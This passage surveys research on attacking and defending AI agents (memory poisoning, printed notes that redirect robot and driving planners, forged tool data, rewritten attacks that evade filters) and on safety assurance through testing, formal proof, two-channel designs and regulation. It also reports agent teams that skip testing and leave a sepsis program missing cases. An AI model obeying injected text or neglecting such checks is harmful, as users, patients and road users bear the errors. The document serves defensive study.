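Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only a list of facts that left it out, so the instruction had no effect. When the researchers used another model to refine the instruction for each memory system, the share of affected tasks rose to between 9% and 46%.

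In longer sequences of up to 60 tasks, the effect weakened over time in every system except Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in view. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and the others' to between 1.5% and 5.3%, because the false note had to compete with many genuine ones. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger for an assistant that someone has used for months. Even so, with Memora the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of these sequences.

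Making an agent's memory more selective involves a trade-off. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and recalling more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives false information more ways in. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

### Robots that follow written notes

A robot that plans with a vision-language model can read text, so anyone who can put written instructions in front of its camera can try to control it. Unlike the printed patterns that fool object detectors, these instructions work because the model reads them correctly.

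Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's table with coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. They gave each photograph to three models with an order, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. The table also held one of 20 printed notes that tried to change the plan. Each model faced 1,800 such trials:

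| Model | Mentioned the note in its reasoning | Complied when it mentioned the note | Complied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5% |

The last column is roughly the product of the other two, so a model can resist either by overlooking the note or by reading and rejecting it. Overlooking it is a poor defence, since a larger or better-placed note might be noticed. A harmless greeting and notes that looked like ordinary labels never caused a wrong plan. Notes that claimed authority over the robot worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the order.

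More detailed orders did not help. When the order spelled out the whole sorting rule, notes that redefined the rule succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, up from zero on both. The detailed order may have made the rule more prominent and so given the note something to replace. The arm never moved in these tests, so they show only that the plans were corrupted.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested models on photographs from the camera of a small real vehicle whose way was blocked by another vehicle. The correct command was to stop. GPT-4o chose to proceed 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the blocking vehicle, and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42% respectively. These are rates of wrong commands, not crashes. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision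 but still cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

They also ran a closed-loop test in a drone simulator with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof until a sign appeared on the other one, and then it landed on the debris in 92% of runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

The simplest remedy is to hide all text from the model. Samarakoon and colleagues did this with software that detects text and paints over it, and none of the notes worked any more. Telling the model to ignore written instructions was less reliable, and GPT-4o still failed 6.7% of the time. But hiding all text is impractical for a robot that has to read medicine labels or a car that has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of an advertisement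 and, when told to drive forward, ignored a "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene, for example by checking for people on a roof that a sign presents as a safe landing place.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text from tools. This works well against known attacks. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and only 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded.

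The same model did far worse with false data. In 108 other attacks, an outsider wrote text that looked like information from a trusted tool, such as an email sender's name. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with wrong facts, so there was no injected instruction for it to ignore. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions flagged none of the 108.

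The 0.2% is probably too favourable as well, because the attacks were fixed in advance. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite an attack several times, based on whether the previous version had worked. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded despite it.

### Separating the plan from the data

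CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't depend on a model's ability to recognise an attack. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. In the library example, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no web page. It writes a short program that reads the page, extracts the Saturday opening time and creates a calendar entry for that time.
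2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the page and returns a time. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels the time with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

The planning model never reads the visitor's comment, so the comment can't add a step to the plan. It can still make the quarantined model return 6 am instead of 10 am. The labels are meant to limit the damage from such errors. For example, a policy might let a web page supply the time for a private calendar entry but not the account number for a payment.

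Like an authentication tag, a label doesn't show whether a value is true, so a strict policy also blocks correct values. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat and sends him a message about a meeting. If a policy requires every recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the message even when the address is right. Their addition to CaMeL checks the plan against some policies before any tool runs, so that the planning model can repair a bad plan early.

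CaMeL also has trouble when the untrusted text determines the steps. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the planning model can't write the plan without reading the list.

### What the protection costs

Choi and colleagues measured both sides of the trade on GPT-5.2:

| Defence added to the model's training | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
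|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters in field names, which an outsider can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Limited permissions (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of sources | 0% | 36.5% |

Separation without tracking still let 25% of the attacks through, so tracking provided the rest of the protection. The tracking also has to be free of bugs. CaMeL's normal tracking mode let 23.1% through because a bug dropped the labels whenever the quarantined model extracted a value.

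Other tests show a similar loss of usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 45% to 5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 70% to 32.5%. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models they tested. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable.

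Much of the loss in completed tasks depends on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies that track sources. On the same tasks, with AgentDojo's built-in defence, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks. Both policies cut successful attacks to below 1%, but the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under one and only 33.2% under the other. The stricter policy came from FIDES, a Microsoft design whose developers reported only "a modest loss in utility" in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The two papers' results may differ because FIDES has its own planner, which can selectively hide untrusted information from the model.

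Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model can't look at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a branch for every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's main result, that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the protected agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved. It solved 31, or 28%, on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

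False content on the screen could also steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan. Foerster and colleagues added a second model to check what the first one reported, but the check did not reliably stop their attacks, even at a setting that raised many false alarms.

### Limited permissions and human confirmation

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The library assistant needs to read web pages and add calendar entries, but not to send email. With only those permissions, it couldn't follow an instruction in a comment to forward the user's messages, though it would still make the 6 am booking. Progent, which sets such limits for each task, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests. For many agents, limiting permissions is probably a better first step than strict tracking, which suits tasks where one wrong action would be very damaging.

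The way a user phrases a request also affects how often attacks succeed. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54% when it left the choice of action to outside text. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for both kinds of request, partly because it often limited the agent to reading when the user had named no action.

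An agent can ask a person to confirm payments, deletions and other consequential actions. This works only if the person sees information that the false input hasn't affected. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents that asked for approval before adding an outsider's changes to a project. Each agent displayed reasoning based on the false data, so the changes looked safe. A better confirmation screen would take the important details directly from their source. In the library example, it could show the proposed 6 am visit next to the official opening hours. Agents should also ask sparingly, since people who have to approve dozens of routine actions will probably stop reading the requests.

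### One faulty agent in a team

Developers often divide work among several agents, and the structure of the team affects how far one agent's error spreads. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares three structures after making one agent faulty or inserting errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 23.7 percentage points in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 in a team of equals and by 5.5 in a hierarchy. The paper attributes the hierarchy's smaller drop to the agent at the top, which saw several versions of the same answer and could reject a bad one. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the effect sizes may be out of date, but the explanation doesn't depend on the model.

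A hierarchy doesn't help in this way if each agent does a different part of the job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often behaved less ethically than one agent running the same model, even though no agent was faulty. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause.

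In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. That would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

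The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

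Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they discovered this, they were also less likely to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to about four among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and repair.

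This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. The language model that classified the agents' behaviour was given the number of cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The explanation also fitted the recommender task less well.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. These are the average gains in the share of sepsis cases caught:

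| Change | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points, possibly chance |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 32 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. All the teams used Claude models, so other models may respond differently. A safety lead is also a single point of failure. If it reads the same false data as its team, it could approve the same bad result.

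Adding agents therefore doesn't always add redundancy. If eight coders each write a different part of a program, and each has a 99% chance of getting it right, the whole program is correct only 92% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Voting could correct some of these errors only if several agents did the same job. Even then, agents that run on the same model often share its mistakes, and they may all read the same web page or memory. In the library example, an extra agent would help if it looked up the opening hours somewhere else and could stop the booking, but if it only read the first agent's notes, it would probably approve 6 am too.

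## What can testing and proof show about the whole system?

Testing can show that a system rarely fails, but not that it fails rarely enough for an aircraft or a driverless car. Proof can rule out some failures completely, but only in a mathematical model of the system, which has to include assumptions about the sensors. Pairing a well-tested complex system with a very simple backup that has been proved correct can support stronger claims than testing alone, provided the two share almost nothing. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but it is still unclear what engineers should prove.

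### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose engineers want to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is

e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours on average, engineers would have to test it without a failure for −ln(0.05) × 10⁹ hours, which is about 3 billion hours or 342,000 years. A system that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the time to 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then changed the software, they would have to start again, because the repair might have introduced a new fault.

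Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the target of one failure per billion hours reasonable for aircraft, though it may look excessive. Even if a critical system meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. At one failure per 10 million hours, the same fleet could expect about ten failures of each critical system over that period.

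Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failing on a given input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so those that remain cause failures more and more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused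 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what a failure-free test should lead someone to believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it will survive another u hours after t hours without a failure is

t / (t + u)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. A developer's good record adds little confidence. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one about a 92% chance of success.

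Simulation is the obvious way to get more test hours. If 10,000 simulators each ran at 100 times normal speed, they would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject after two decades and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But doubts about the test then matter more than the number of hours. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that would cause a crash, no amount of simulated driving removes that 1%. They also reject the common reading that their work sets a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

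All these calculations assume that conditions occur as often in testing as in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the conditions, as the researchers did when they selected which bits to flip in OpenPilot.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property. It covers every case in the model, including cases no test would reach. The Simplex guarantee for stationary obstacles and the proofs about ethical choices are examples.

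In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described two weaknesses in such proofs. The proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Software that checks every step of a proof has greatly reduced the first problem, but the second remains. A bridge engineer can allow for an inaccurate model by using thicker beams, but software seldom has an equivalent, because a small departure from the model can change its behaviour completely.

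Neural networks add a problem of scale. Suppose a tiny network calculates how hard to brake as

y = 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

where x is a scaled sensor reading between 0 and 2. Engineers want to prove that y never falls below 0.5. The first "max" lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Treating them separately puts y between 0 and 3, which proves nothing useful. The engineers can get a better answer by splitting the range. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is 0, so y is at least 1. For x from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 1. That completes the proof.

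Each "max" can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 of them could have about a million billion cases. Verification software avoids checking most of these cases in small networks, but the largest models have billions of weights. A research agenda from October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues), still describes severe difficulties in verifying large general-purpose models directly.

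The property to be proved is hard to state when a system relies on a camera. To prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, engineers would need an exact rule for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and they use a neural network largely because they don't have such a rule. Researchers can instead prove that the network's label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This covers slight noise but not fog, a sticker or an unusual pose. It also doesn't establish that the original label was correct, and a network that mislabels the original image would mislabel the slightly changed versions in the same way.

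Zheng and colleagues therefore want to verify the system around the model. In their design, the neural network turns sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, and conventional software uses that description to make decisions. Rules about collisions concern objects, so engineers can state them in terms of this description and check them against it. A report of a pedestrian should include the supporting evidence, the uncertainty, how long the report remains valid and the conditions in which the network is reliable. The design also includes a Simplex-style monitor and backup controller.

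This would open much more of the system to proof, but it wouldn't prove that the description is right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that noise and perception errors carry over into it. Their design also doesn't suit driving models that go straight from images to a planned path well, because these models produce no list of objects to check.

### Contracts between components

Engineers can verify a large system in pieces by giving each component a contract, which guarantees something about the component's output if its inputs and surroundings meet stated conditions. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's conditions, the guarantees combine into a proof about the whole chain.

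The braking car could have these contracts, with invented values:

| Component | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | no dense fog, no hostile laser | measured distance is within 1 m of the true one |
| Braking software | distance is within 1 m, speed is at most 20 m/s | orders full braking when the measured distance reaches 32 m |
| Brakes | dry road, working brakes | slow the car at 7 m/s², with a total delay of at most 0.1 s |

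The true distance is at least 31 m when the measured distance reaches 32 m. The car travels up to 2 m during the delay and needs 28.6 m to stop, so it stops at least 0.4 m short of the obstacle.

Now suppose an attacker's laser makes the LiDAR read 10 m too far. The true distance is 22 m when the software orders braking and 20 m when the brakes act, so the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. Every contract is still true and the proof is still correct, but the proof doesn't cover this case. Each contract's guarantee applies only under its conditions, and the attack violates the LiDAR's condition. The LiDAR's guarantee therefore no longer applies, and neither does the software's, which depends on it.

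Separate teams can also make conflicting assumptions. Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues, in *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a car that gets its distance to the car ahead from LiDAR and from radio messages between cars. Reliability engineers ask what happens if a sensor breaks, but assume that data from a working sensor is trustworthy. Control engineers allow for some false data, but assume that at least half the sensors are trustworthy and that the set of sensors doesn't change. Fog can break these assumptions by disabling the LiDAR, which leaves only the radio, and an attacker can reach the radio from outside the car. Ruchkin and colleagues propose writing a contract for each analysis, so that software can detect when one analysis violates another's assumptions.

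A contract can also allow for occasional failure. If each of three contracts, including its conditions, holds in at least 99.9% of situations, all three hold together in at least 99.7%, whether or not their failures are independent. This bound is useful for accidents, but an attacker will try to create the situations in which a contract fails.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" when its conditions don't hold. The car could then slow down in fog. But a false echo that looks normal would not trigger the report, so the contract depends on the same detection methods as everything else.

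### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Multiplying the failure rates of two programs is usually a mistake, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a special case in which a similar multiplication is valid.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all.

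For the simple channel, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, it always shuts down the reactor when necessary, so the whole system can't fail.
2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does.
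3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. It therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand.

It follows that

chance of system failure ≤ chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple channel is imperfect

With 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

This works only if either channel can make the system safe on its own and the simple one is plausibly perfect. Evidence for perfection could include a formal proof and tests without a failure. A single failure in testing disproves the claim, and the developers then have to replace the channel.

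The doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. If the engineers misunderstood what the system should do, both channels may contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that a shared cause defeats both:

chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × (the product above)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the limit in their example:

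| Complex channel fails | Simple channel is imperfect | Shared cause | Limit for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | ignored | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

From the second row to the third, the product becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the limit only halves. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper, confirms that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. One way to handle this dependence is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident in a figure of 1 in 10,000 for the complex channel and 90% confident in the same figure for the simple one can be at least 85% confident in 1 in 100 million for the system.

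A car with an AI and a simple obstacle detector resembles Sizewell B, but both channels may use the same LiDAR. If the LiDAR gives a dangerously wrong distance on 1 in 10,000 occasions when the car needs to brake, that error rate alone is ten times the 1 in 100,000 calculated by multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby cite Qantas flight 72 as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design.

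A second channel also adds false alarms, because either channel can act alone. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but usually safe, whereas unnecessary hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

The rest of the system must also act on a correct warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel monitor, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. The mistake was in the requirements, so a proof that each program met its requirements would not have found it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend monitoring properties of the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel is in each tank.

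### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to take years of expert work. The proof for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

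The proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program, run on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, exits normally on any input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

On 30 October, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are more widely used but harder to model. Both projects proved properties of the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

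A language model can write proofs even though it makes mistakes, because a small, verified program checks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Sha's sorting example divides the work in the same way.

AI has therefore made proofs less work to write. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems described that way can still have bugs.

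Proof is probably most useful for the conventional code in a control architecture, including voters, monitors and the programs that decode incoming messages. A memory error in a decoder could let an attacker take over a car's software. A proof could rule out that error, but it wouldn't show that the message is true. This kind of proof also wouldn't have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS ran as designed.

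The two-channel formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If cheaper proofs reduced the chance that the simple channel is imperfect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the limit for the whole system would fall only from 2 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000, because the shared causes would remain.

### What the rules ask for

Standards for cars mostly require careful development and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and none requires 3 billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach in aviation, where the rules required a tiny failure rate but accepted evidence that couldn't demonstrate it. In their 2011 article, they argue that good practice is evidence that software may have no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. They also complain that hardly anyone collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

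ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, grades hazards from A to D based on how serious the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Kölbl and Leue, in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, grade the main hazards of automated driving D because a failure could kill someone, the system is active for much of the trip and a driver may be unable to respond. For grades C and D, the standard recommends formal verification of the software architecture. The standard's numerical limits apply to random hardware faults, not to software bugs.

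In 2018, Kölbl and Leue objected that the standard's first edition and the draft of its second let designers rely on a driver to take over, and that they treated functions such as steering and braking in isolation. A driverless car has no such driver, and its functions may have to act as backups for one another.

ISO 21448, the standard for performance limits, requires developers to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles on safety requirements, selecting and checking training data, and monitoring after release. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

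Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy and backup plans. Where appropriate, they also need measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no failure rate and doesn't require formal proof.

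It also doesn't apply directly to most of the machines in this field. Article 2 of the Act leaves cars and aircraft under their own EU approval laws, though the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. For other high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 set two starting dates: 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the dates in the current consolidated text may differ.
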